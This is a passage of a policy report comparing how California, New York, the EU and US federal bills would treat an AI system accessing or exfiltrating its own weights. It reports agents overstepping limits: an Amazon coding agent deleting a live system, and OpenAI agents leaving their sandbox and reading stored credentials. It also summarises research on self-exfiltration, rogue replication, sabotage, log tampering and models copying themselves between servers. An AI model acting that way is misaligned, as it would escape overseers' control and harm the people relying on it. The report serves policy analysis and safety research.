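New York's amended law has the same injury condition and a similar deception clause. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 15 days from discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

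### The European five-day rule

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to, or transfer of, weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The same rule therefore covers both spies and AI systems.

The definition is broader than the term suggests. It includes access alone, so it could cover an agent that opened a checkpoint and copied nothing. It is less clear whether the company would have to report this, because the reporting rule applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach" and gives exfiltration as an example. The company could argue that brief access to one file was not serious.

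Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Giving companies less time to report stolen weights than a death makes sense if the purpose is to contain an ongoing incident. While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

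Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act binds them all, and it requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and other companies must do so another way.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, without mentioning weights. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft of weights was not a serious incident if it had not yet harmed anyone, whereas signatories have expressly promised to report such thefts.

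Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that missed the five-day deadline would weaken its claim that it complies with the Act. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not shut down a copy that the developer used in-house or one on somebody else's server.

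### What the federal proposals cover

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has a definition of "loss-of-control scenario" that resembles the one in H.R. 9917. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which is enough:

- acting against instructions or programming;
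- deviating from rules that people have set;
- altering operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operating beyond the intended scope;
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

H.R. 9917 has much of the same content as the Senate bill but arranges it differently. Its general test is the pursuit of an unintended goal, which is one of seven items in the Senate bill. Three of the other Senate items reappear as examples, with slightly different wording. H.R. 9917 also adds weight access. The Senate bill has no separate item for this, but an agent that opened its weights against instructions would already satisfy that bill's first item.

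S. 2938 defines loss of control so broadly that it would include a chatbot writing 300 words when someone asked for 200. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely such incidents are, and it would not require anyone to report them. The broad definition is therefore less worrying than it would be in a law about shutdown orders. Developers would have to give the department their model weights if it requested them, which would create another place from which someone could steal them.

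Of these proposals, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has the clearest trigger for reporting incidents involving model weights. The July 2026 text, introduced by Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.), uses California's list of access, modification and exfiltration but does not require an injury. A developer would have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident had happened. The emergency rule works better here than in California because a theft of weights counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt.

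The clause has no condition about harm or risk, though, so it also covers an engineer who opens the wrong folder. The Commerce Department might receive many reports of minor permission errors. That would be a tolerable nuisance, since a report does not in itself lead to a shutdown. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, says that under the bill the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". H.R. 9917 uses a similarly sensitive trigger for a much stronger power.

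Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of H.R. 9917, has posted the text of another bill that would cover earlier warning signs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* refers to evidence that weights "have been exfiltrated or materially compromised" and to behaviour suggesting that a model is "autonomously attempting to exfiltrate model weights". It would therefore cover a failed attempt, which H.R. 9917 does not because it uses the word "attaining". It also mentions helping with an unauthorised transfer in other ways, which would fit a model that talked an employee into copying the files.

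Three larger proposals appeared or changed in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on December 4:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises mandatory incident reporting but does not define an incident. It also describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is a test of danger and not of whether a listed event has occurred.
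- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor.

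Hashim and colleagues mention no weight trigger in their comparison of the three bills, so the July FRONTIER text remains the best evidence of how this group of bills might treat the event. They report that none of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, had a clause restricting state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without such a clause, a federal trigger would give companies another definition to follow in addition to the states' definitions.

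### One theft under each set of rules

On Monday, March 1, 2027, an agent doing research inside an AI company breaks into the storage that holds its own weights and copies them to a rented server abroad. It doesn't try to hide this, and nobody is hurt. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an engineer notices the outgoing transfer and works out what happened.

We assume that the model exceeds every law's size threshold, that the company sells it in Europe and has signed the Code, and that no test was under way. We also assume that each bill is in force as drafted, with any necessary regulations in place.

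| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Must the company report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, because nobody is hurt and the agent did not deceive anyone | Office of Emergency Services, if at all | None (March 17 if reportable) |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 1, 2027 | No, for the same reasons | Office in the Department of Financial Services, if at all | None (March 5 if reportable) |
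| RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced | Probably, as evidence of increased risk | Attorney General and homeland security division | March 5 |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably, as an increase in risk | California Attorney General | March 5 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | EU AI Office and, if appropriate, national authorities | March 7 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Yes | Commerce Department | March 5 |
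| H.R. 9917 | Bill | Yes, if the agent was pursuing an unintended goal | Department of Homeland Security | March 17 |
| S. 2938 | Bill | No reporting duty | Not applicable | None |

If a copy of one of the world's most powerful models is on a stranger's server, neither California nor New York requires the company to tell anyone promptly. California might learn something later, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This delay is hard to defend, because a theft that might still be reversible on the first day may not be by the time the summary arrives.

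Small changes to the story would change some of these answers. If the agent had disabled a monitor and lied about it, the company would probably have to report in California by March 17 and in New York by March 5. If the agent had opened the files without copying them, the answer under the FRONTIER Act would stay the same, but the answer under SB 1047 would probably change to no.

If the agent already had permission to read its weights, but not to send them anywhere, H.R. 9917's clause would not apply, as in the earlier file-conversion case. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 avoid this gap by listing exfiltration separately, though SB 53 would still require that someone be injured. Congress could fix H.R. 9917's clause by adding exfiltration to it.

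### Models below the compute threshold

All of these answers assume that the law covers the model in the first place. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the July FRONTIER text and S. 2938 set the same threshold, which is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the main training run at about six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about

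6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is less than half the limit. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the count can stay low even when the weight files are enormous.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

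If Kaplan counts operations as the statutes do, the weight clause in California's SB 53 does not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even if someone steals one and people die. Anthropic could still be a "frontier developer", since training one model above the operations limit is enough. But the clause covers only incidents involving the weights of a "frontier model", which must itself exceed the limit. For other models, SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents. The New York law and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model in essentially the same way, so they have the same problem.

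Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still determines which models it covers by size.

The statutory count of computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) or other material modification. The statute does not specify whether to include the computing power that a larger model used to write training examples for a smaller one, so two companies could train similar models and report different totals. Outsiders would struggle to check either total, especially if their own estimates are usually too high.

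This is less of a problem in the EU, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of their capabilities or reach. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds, but the example above, at 4.8 × 10^25 operations, would be covered in the EU and exempt in California.

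H.R. 9917 sets its threshold at $100 million worth of computing power, which may be close to the state laws' threshold in operations. At the earlier illustrative price, $100 million buys 50 million accelerator-hours. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is about 7 × 10^25 operations. Chips that are twice as fast for the same price would bring it to about 1.4 × 10^26. The bill would therefore cover some models that the state laws miss today, but its threshold in operations would rise as computing became cheaper.

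Officials would have different powers to correct these limits under each measure. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. Under S. 2938, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. H.R. 9917 is the most flexible because it provides for yearly updates by rule.

The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The department would have to take advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

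A rule about stolen weights would make more sense if it covered developers based on the company rather than on each model. The FRONTIER text already defines "large" developers by their revenue and by whether they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, but only among companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If Congress removed that condition and applied the weight clause to every advanced model a large developer holds, the developer would not have to count operations before deciding whether to report a theft.

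## The argument for singling out weight access

California and New York require a report on stolen weights only after someone has died or suffered an injury. H.R. 9917 would let the government order a shutdown before any harm occurs. The bill has no findings section, so its text does not explain why an AI system that opens its own weights belongs on the same list as one that subverts a shutdown mechanism. Anyone who wants to defend the clause has to piece the argument together, roughly like this:

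1. A developer can stop a model only if it controls the computers that run it.
2. Nobody can recall a copy that has left those computers, and whoever holds it can copy it again.
3. An AI system seldom has a legitimate reason to take its own weights unasked, so false alarms should be few.
4. Access comes before the harm, so acting on it leaves time to prevent the harm.
5. Access is a fact that computers can record, whereas people have to infer a system's goals.

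The conclusion is that the law should treat unauthorised weight access as a trigger in its own right.

Researchers have published versions of the claims about control and recall. The claim about legitimate reasons has some support from an online debate, but the inference from that claim to "few false alarms" is a reconstruction. The claims about timing and records are also reconstructions, although people have made similar points about AI risk in general.

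The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. Control and recall become a problem once a copy is outside the developer's computers, but the clause applies as soon as a system gains access to its weights, which may never lead to a copy. Only the claim about timing connects access to the loss of control, so a critic can agree that self-exfiltration is an emergency and still doubt that access is one.

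### Stopping a model means stopping computers

Stopping a model means ending its processes on the machines where it is running. A developer can do that only on machines it owns or rents, or whose owners cooperate.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI system. The developer can carry out the first three, which are monitoring, cutting network connections or credentials, and shutting down the model. Shutdown fails if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. Someone then has to persuade or compel a data-centre operator to act, then network companies, and finally an electricity utility. The last response is the most disruptive and least precise.

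But a developer can own every computer involved and still not be in control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defined a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. Such a deployment would not need access to the weights if it used the company's regular server.

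An agent can also do damage through the access its job gives it. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution legitimately deploys but that exceeds its intended limits. They consider the second case the nearer-term priority because today's AI systems are already capable of it. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

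More capable systems could do worse in the same way. The essay *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* treats sabotage as a main danger from AI of roughly human ability. An AI system could quietly spoil the safety research it was supposed to be helping with, without ever leaving its developer's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides possible catastrophes into those that involve a rogue deployment and those that don't.

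A defender of the clause can accept all of this and still argue that controlling the computers is necessary for stopping a model, though not sufficient. The developer can switch off an agent once somebody notices it wrecking a database, but can't switch off a copy on a stranger's server. The bill also has other triggers, for concealment and for sabotage of a shutdown, so the weight clause doesn't have to cover every case. This reply works, but a defender who relies on it can't also claim that weight access is the most likely route to disaster.

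A scenario from Colgan and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the clause. A developer licenses its closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm falsified logs. The developer can't shut the agent down because it never controlled the hardware. Yet nobody stole the weights, since the licence authorised the copy. If copies beyond the developer's reach are the problem, a rule about *unauthorised* access misses those created by ordinary business contracts. The bill's concealment provision would probably apply because of the false logs, and the firm could still shut the agent down if it found out in time.

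### A copy outside can multiply

MIRI (2024), a Berkeley research institute that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, called the release of weights "an irreversible action" in a submission to the US Commerce Department about open-weight models. It thought there was probably no way to regain control of weights that were already widely available, unless there was some technical safeguard. It mentioned research on models that would run only on particular chips. Leaks had already happened by then. Meta lost control of its LLaMA-1 weights through one, and the French developer Mistral reported another after someone anonymously posted a link on 4chan.

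A secret copy on one rented server is not yet widely available, and the authorities might still find it. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) accepts that officials might be able to stop the weights from spreading if only a limited group had them. But they would find it very hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. According to Barnett, proving that a model has been deleted is an unsolved problem even for a cooperative developer, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies across many chips.

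*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, describes what an escaped model might do next. In its scenario, agents earn money, acquire computing power, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents could earn money through fraud. METR estimated that 5% of the market for email scams that impersonate executives or suppliers would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents might use shell companies to pass basic identity checks when buying chips, and they could spread their computers across many hidden sites.

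The analysis shows that each step is possible more convincingly than it shows that an agent would manage all of them. It would be hard for an agent to take 5% of a criminal market from experienced criminals while the police and its former developer were looking for it. METR's own assessment in spring 2026 concluded that agents inside AI companies at the time could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust against security measures and monitoring. But METR also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

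#### How much hardware a copy needs

The best reason to doubt that a stolen copy would spread is that a large model won't run on just any computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-copying agents from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative, which faces extra barriers. If the agent runs on a frontier model, it must first exfiltrate or recreate the weights, and then it may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

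A rough calculation shows how much. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of its accelerators. Two common types of accelerator have 141 GB and 80 GB of memory:

1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1, so at least 8 accelerators;

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13.

These are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Eight of the larger accelerators have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 128 GB for this, while thirteen of the smaller ones leave only 40 GB.

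| Size of the weights | Accelerators with 141 GB | Accelerators with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes (for example, after compression) | 4 | 7 |
| 1 terabyte | 8 | 13 |
| 2 terabytes | 15 | 25, with no working memory left |

An escaped model therefore couldn't hide on hacked laptops or ordinary web servers and still run at full speed. Software can keep some of the weights on disk and load them as needed, but the model then runs far more slowly.

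Eight accelerators are not many by industry standards, though, and they fit in a single server. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, that server would cost about $140,000 a year. A thousand of them would cost about $140 million a year, which is less than METR's estimate of fraud revenue. The need for hardware makes it harder for an agent to start up elsewhere and gives investigators something to look for, but it doesn't make replication impossible.

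A model that has its own weights also isn't restricted to places that governments already watch. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run. Colgan and colleagues likewise note that the data centres that could run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

#### Whether an escaped copy would matter

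Some sceptics accept that copies could spread but doubt that this would be a catastrophe. In *But have the weights left the server*, the forum debate about OpenAI's escaped agents, one participant compared the prospect to the computer viruses of the early 1980s. The participant argued that rogue AI systems would do damage but would not take over, because they could not improve themselves faster than the AI systems inside the companies. The same participant also worried that their presence might make it impossible to pause AI development. Barnett also accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

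On more philosophical grounds, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that it is "far from clear" that exfiltrated weights would count as an escape by the agent that took them. That depends on whether all copies of a model's weights are part of one agent. If each copy cares only about its own goals, the copy on the outside is a separate agent, and the original may not care whether that copy succeeds.

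Whether AI systems identify with their copies could affect how often they try to escape, because a system that doesn't has less reason to make a copy. Once a copy exists, officials would want to stop it whether or not philosophers regarded it as the same agent. A rule about weights has the advantage that lawmakers don't have to settle that question.

### How many alarms would be false

One participant in the forum debate doubted that OpenAI's weights had left the company, because models can hardly ever reach their own weights. To get them, a model would have to move a long way through the company's systems. If that is right, there should be hardly any innocent cases of weight access that could be mistaken for loss of control.

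That description fits an agent in a test sandbox, but not one that does machine-learning research, and agents now do much of that research at the leading developers. They convert weight files, fine-tune models and compare checkpoints every day. Such an agent may have a good reason to open weights that its instructions didn't mention. If a model suddenly performs badly, for instance, the agent might open last week's checkpoint to find out when the problem began. It would do this without being asked, and whether it had permission may depend on how someone set up a folder months earlier.

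Even a low rate of mistakes would then produce many alarms. Suppose a company's agents open weight files 10,000 times a day, and one time in 1,000 the agent lacks proper permission. That makes ten unauthorised accesses a day, or 3,650 a year. If the agents also make one real attempt to escape each year, only about one alarm in 3,650 is for a real attempt. Cutting the mistakes to one in 100,000 would still leave about 37 false alarms a year for each real one. The numbers are invented, but any company whose agents routinely handle weights will have a similar problem.

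Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, people may end up "crying wolf" over events that fall short of it, and the public may come to see the danger as speculative. A shutdown order over a badly configured folder could easily have that effect.

The same paper recommends restricting an agent's permissions to the minimum it needs for its task. Doing this thoroughly would also make the premise about false alarms more accurate. If an agent can open only the files for its current job, finding it anywhere else means that an access control has failed or that somebody has made a mistake worth knowing about. If permissions are loose, the same event means very little. The trigger's reliability therefore depends on how strictly the company limits permissions, which the weight-access clause does not regulate.

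Copying weights to an outside server is a much clearer sign of lost control than opening them. Companies move weights between data centres, but they choose the destinations. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for an agent to send its own weights, unasked, to a server its developer doesn't know about. The premise is probably true if "take" means self-exfiltration. But the bill's clause uses the broader word "access", and on that reading the premise is already doubtful for research agents.

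### How much time access leaves

To do harm with an outside copy of its weights, an agent normally has to open the weight files, send them out, find suitable hardware, start the model there and do something dangerous. Access is the first of these steps, so a developer that notices it could have several chances to intervene.

The first steps may go very quickly, however. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, while H.R. 9917 allows 15 days for a report. People may also take a while to notice. Participants in the forum debate complained that OpenAI had not known for days that its agents were out of their sandbox. Barnett thinks that even putting a developer under surveillance as soon as a dangerous model existed might not be enough, because the weights could already have left.

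Access by the AI system also does not always come first. If a model persuades an employee to copy the files, the earliest event in the storage records is an authorized person making a copy, which looks like ordinary work.

These objections would be decisive if the only aim were to keep the weights inside, but it also matters how soon officials learn that a copy has left. On the first day, there may be only one copy, on a server that one hosting company can switch off. The agent or its accomplice still has to obtain eight or more accelerators and keep them running. If officials hear about the theft only after someone has been injured, as under California's rule, there may by then be many copies and no way to count them.

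A shutdown order under H.R. 9917 goes to the company whose system caused the incident, and it would not stop a copy on someone else's computer. It could still help if the original agent was about to send out another copy or was directing the copy already outside the company. Otherwise, the most urgent job is to find the missing copy. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to tell somebody immediately, but a weaker reason to shut down the developer's own service.

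### Records are easier to check than goals

In their advice on preparing for loss of control, Stix and colleagues focused on "extrinsic" factors, such as the permissions people give a system and the environment in which they deploy it. They set aside "intrinsic" factors, meaning the system's capabilities and tendencies, because researchers do not understand well enough how these contribute to loss of control. This parallels the earlier point that storage logs show which files an agent opened but not what it wanted.

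MIRI expected models' goals to remain difficult to determine. As models become more capable, they may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of their goals. MIRI considered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, a striking early example of a model that recognised a test. A rule based only on file access can be applied without determining the model's goals.

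But the record may be missing or wrong. An agent with enough privileges to reach the weights may also have enough to alter the logs. If it reads the copy in an accelerator's memory, the file storage system may record nothing. In the forum debate, one side argued that an agent moving through its own company's systems would set off many more signals than one that escaped a sandbox and attacked an outside company. The other side asked whether anyone could have tampered with the logs, and pointed out that OpenAI seemed to be relying heavily on AI to investigate its own agents. If the logs can't be trusted, the absence of a record is weak evidence that nothing happened. Even a complete log would not settle whether a permission set by mistake counts as authorisation.

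The claim about records conflicts with the claim about false alarms. The obvious way to exclude innocent research agents is to ask why the agent opened the files. H.R. 9917 does this if weight access counts only when the system is pursuing an unintended goal. The rule then produces fewer false alarms, but officials have to prove what goal the system was pursuing, which the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. If the law drops the goal requirement, officials can rely on the logs, but they have to deal with every case where a misconfigured folder let an agent open the weights.

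Making exfiltration the trigger for the strongest powers would ease this conflict. Like access, the destination of a transfer can be recorded, and it separates innocent cases from dangerous ones much better than access does. However, officials would act perhaps 13 minutes later.

### Events, harms and capabilities as triggers

A law could let the government step in after a certain amount of harm, or when tests show that a model has become dangerous. It doesn't have to make intervention depend on weight access or any other event.

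| Type of trigger | Example | What officials must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent opens its own weights without permission | That the event happened | The event may be harmless |
| Harm | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | That the AI system caused the harm | It comes too late for the victims |
| Capability | A model can copy itself and keep running | That the tests measure the danger properly | Experts disagree about what tests show |

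The U.S. House of Representatives bill also contains a harm-based trigger, which is the source of the figures in the table. Such triggers produce few false alarms, and hardly anyone would object to the government acting after ten deaths. They work reasonably well for dangers that don't grow while officials investigate, but poorly for a model that is copying itself, because each copy makes the response harder.

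Stix and colleagues rank loss-of-control scenarios on two scales, which helps explain the difference. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. A count of deaths measures severity. Officials who find a copy of the weights on someone else's server learn a good deal about persistence and almost nothing about severity. This is a reason to have both kinds of trigger, and also a reason not to infer from a weight theft alone that disaster is near.

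Capability-based triggers are meant to apply even earlier. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. They are intended to prepare for serious risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily. Self-replication is an obvious capability to use as a trigger. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares threat models from METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that all of them list self-replication as a core capability, although they divide the subject differently.

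Barnett would set the trigger earliest, at the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. *The Closing Window* includes in this category models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop such systems, and models that someone could modify to do either. Creating one should probably lead at least to monitoring of how the developer runs its models and to surveillance for exfiltration. On this view, a government that waits for weight access acts too late, because restricting training is far easier than controlling copies afterwards.

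Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. In 2024, MIRI said there was "a lot of guesswork" in the capability frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted developers to show that their tests brought out a model's full abilities, that the test tasks measured the dangerous abilities themselves, and that the list of dangers was complete. Barnett still regards this problem as unsolved and concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Someone more worried about the abuse of emergency powers could conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should wait.

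The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two most powerful models shows what can go wrong when officials act on a disputed capability. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the government said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic answered that the vulnerability was narrow, already known to regulators, and shared by competing models. No independent technical standard existed for deciding who was right. Lawfare explained that the Commerce Department can impose this kind of licence requirement immediately by letter, without the usual public notice and comment. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, the export restriction became in effect a worldwide shutdown.

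An event-based trigger would give both sides something more definite to argue about. This matters in an emergency, because the lower rungs of Colgan and colleagues' ladder can fail if people don't agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. A list of events written in advance would remove some of that argument, but people would still have to decide whether a particular event justifies a particular response. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" when using one would be justified.

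The different triggers also work better together, because officials need some measure of a model's capability to know how seriously to take an incident. A model copying itself to a rented server would be an emergency if it could run a criminal business and evade the police, but only a nuisance if it were weak. H.R. 9917 takes capability into account in a rough way. It covers only systems that took a lot of computing power to develop, and tells the Department of Homeland Security to consider capabilities, and how developers make the weights available, when it updates its definitions. The milder measures that the department must consider would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", which could include test results from before anything has gone wrong.

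Congress could make the connection more direct by reserving the strongest powers for exfiltration by models that have shown in tests that they can keep themselves running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that *past* versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, with corresponding safeguards. Companies can rewrite such frameworks whenever they like, so the law would have to require the tests itself.

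## Whether AI systems can and do obtain their own weights

A law that reserved its strongest powers for models able to keep themselves running would depend on tests of that ability. Researchers have built several such tests, and models' scores have risen quickly. But a model that can copy itself may never try to, and an agent may reach its own weights by accident while looking for something else. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to a research cluster and read hundreds of the company's stored passwords and keys, which made such an accident much easier to imagine.

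### Tests of separate skills

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. This benchmark splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as computing power, exfiltrating weights, getting a model running on new computers, and remaining on those computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from the research group Palisade.

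The scoring is generous, because a model gets credit for a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of getting credit:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50.

Whether ten tries is a fair allowance depends on the defences. An agent may get far more than ten if nobody notices its repeated failures, but only one if its first mistake sets off an alarm.

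RepliBench also never tests all four parts in a single run. A model that managed each part half the time would complete all four only about 6% of the time, if success at one part didn't affect the others. Pan and colleagues (2025) tested more of the process at once. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced working copies of itself in 70% of attempts. But the researchers gave it direct access to the machine it was copying itself to, so it didn't have to break in.

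Breaking in has become less of an obstacle since then. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the July incident, it cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly carry out long and complex cyber operations. OpenAI thought the incident showed that these abilities carry over from tests to real systems.

### Copying a model to another server

The Palisade researchers tested the break-in and the copying together. Each run of their main experiment started with two containers (isolated environments) on a server with accelerators. One contained the agent's tools and a set of weight files. The other ran a web application with a security flaw the researchers had planted. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second container and set up a working copy of the model and its harness there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

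| Model doing the copying | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
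| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights are on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave those models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead.

Claude's success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The later figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, but chance can't explain an increase of that size.

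The researchers left out refusals because they were measuring ability. Leaving them out also makes sense for anyone worried about criminals, who can reword a request or, with an open-weight model, train the refusals away. Counting refusals better shows what happens when someone simply asks. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B do equally well when they agree to try, but Qwen's success rate is nearly twice as high when refusals are included.

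The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no other defences, and the accelerators that the new copy needed. More importantly for weight access, the agent already controlled a machine that held the files, and nothing stopped it from reading them. The experiment therefore starts after the event that H.R. 9917 lists as a loss of control.

Even so, many runs failed because the agent couldn't find the files. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It was supposed to start a second agent to copy the weights, but that agent located the weight files in only 26% of runs. These failures happened because the agents were disorganised, not because anyone had built a barrier, so developers shouldn't count on them continuing.

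Some agents worked out that the same weights were publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of using the local files, though the prompt hadn't suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

#### From one copy to many

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next one to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. They had set up each machine to point to the next target, so the copies didn't have to search the internet for one.

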